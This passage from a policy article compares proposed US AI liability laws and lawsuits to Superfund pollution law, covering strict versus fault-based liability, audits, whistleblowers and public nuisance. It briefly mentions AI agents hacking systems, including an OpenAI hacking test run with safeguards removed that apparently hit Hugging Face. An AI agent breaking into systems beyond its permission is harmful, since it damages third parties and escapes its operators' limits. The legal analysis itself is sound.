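The Future of Life Institute's draft comes closest to pollution law because it would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable. Victims could sue individually or as a group, and state attorneys general could seek civil penalties. The draft is harsher than the Superfund law in one respect, because it would void contracts that force others to cover a developer's liability, whereas the Superfund law lets a company arrange for somebody else to reimburse it. A large developer therefore couldn't use its terms of service to make a small customer pay.

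Congress has been considering weaker rules. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the liability would be criminal as well as civil. When Hawley announced the plan in September, he described liability for reckless design and deployment, according to Roll Call. A Taiwanese news summary, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes a somewhat lower bar for holding developers liable, which they would meet if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.

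Both versions depend on fault, so the bill leaves out strict liability, the best-known feature of the Superfund law. It would still help victims of break-ins by amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which already defines the costs of responding to an intrusion but is hard to apply when no person intended it. If victims could use that definition without proving intent, the bill would create something very like Superfund's response costs. A company in Hugging Face's position would have a good case, because OpenAI was running a hacking test with some safeguards removed.

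*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The pollution comparison fits third parties best. A law can help such people by removing the need to prove fault or by making fault easier to prove.

Trahan had earlier worked with the Republican Jay Obernolte on the Great American AI Act, the June draft that would block state laws on AI development and that relies more on oversight than on lawsuits. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that large developers would have to report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, submit to outside audits and avoid retaliating against whistleblowers. Audits and whistleblowers would partly address Ramakrishnan's warning, because both can reveal what a developer would prefer not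 to investigate or disclose.

The AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making its AI available there. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a developer that didn't. Having an agent to serve would save time for anyone suing a developer like Alibaba, but it wouldn't put any money within a court's reach. The requirement would also be hard to enforce against a developer that only posts a free file online.

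Bonta's lawsuit argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which is broadly an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares. American states were using public nuisance against polluters long before 1980. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Public nuisance can also produce something like a fund. In an earlier California case, a court ordered three companies that had promoted lead paint to pay for removing it from old homes, and in 2019 they settled for $305 million. But the prosecutors had to prove that the companies had known the paint was dangerous, so public nuisance doesn't always spare the state from arguing about what a defendant knew.

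Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was the one clear supporter of strict liability at the Senate hearing. He urged Congress to adopt it for AI developers and warned that criminal laws written for humans may fail when prosecutors have to prove intent. Most of the Republicans present were more worried about falling behind China. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". If Congress passes the Hawley–Murphy bill instead of Ohm's recommendation, and an AI agent wrecks a company's systems despite the developer's reasonable care, the company will still have to pay for the cleanup.
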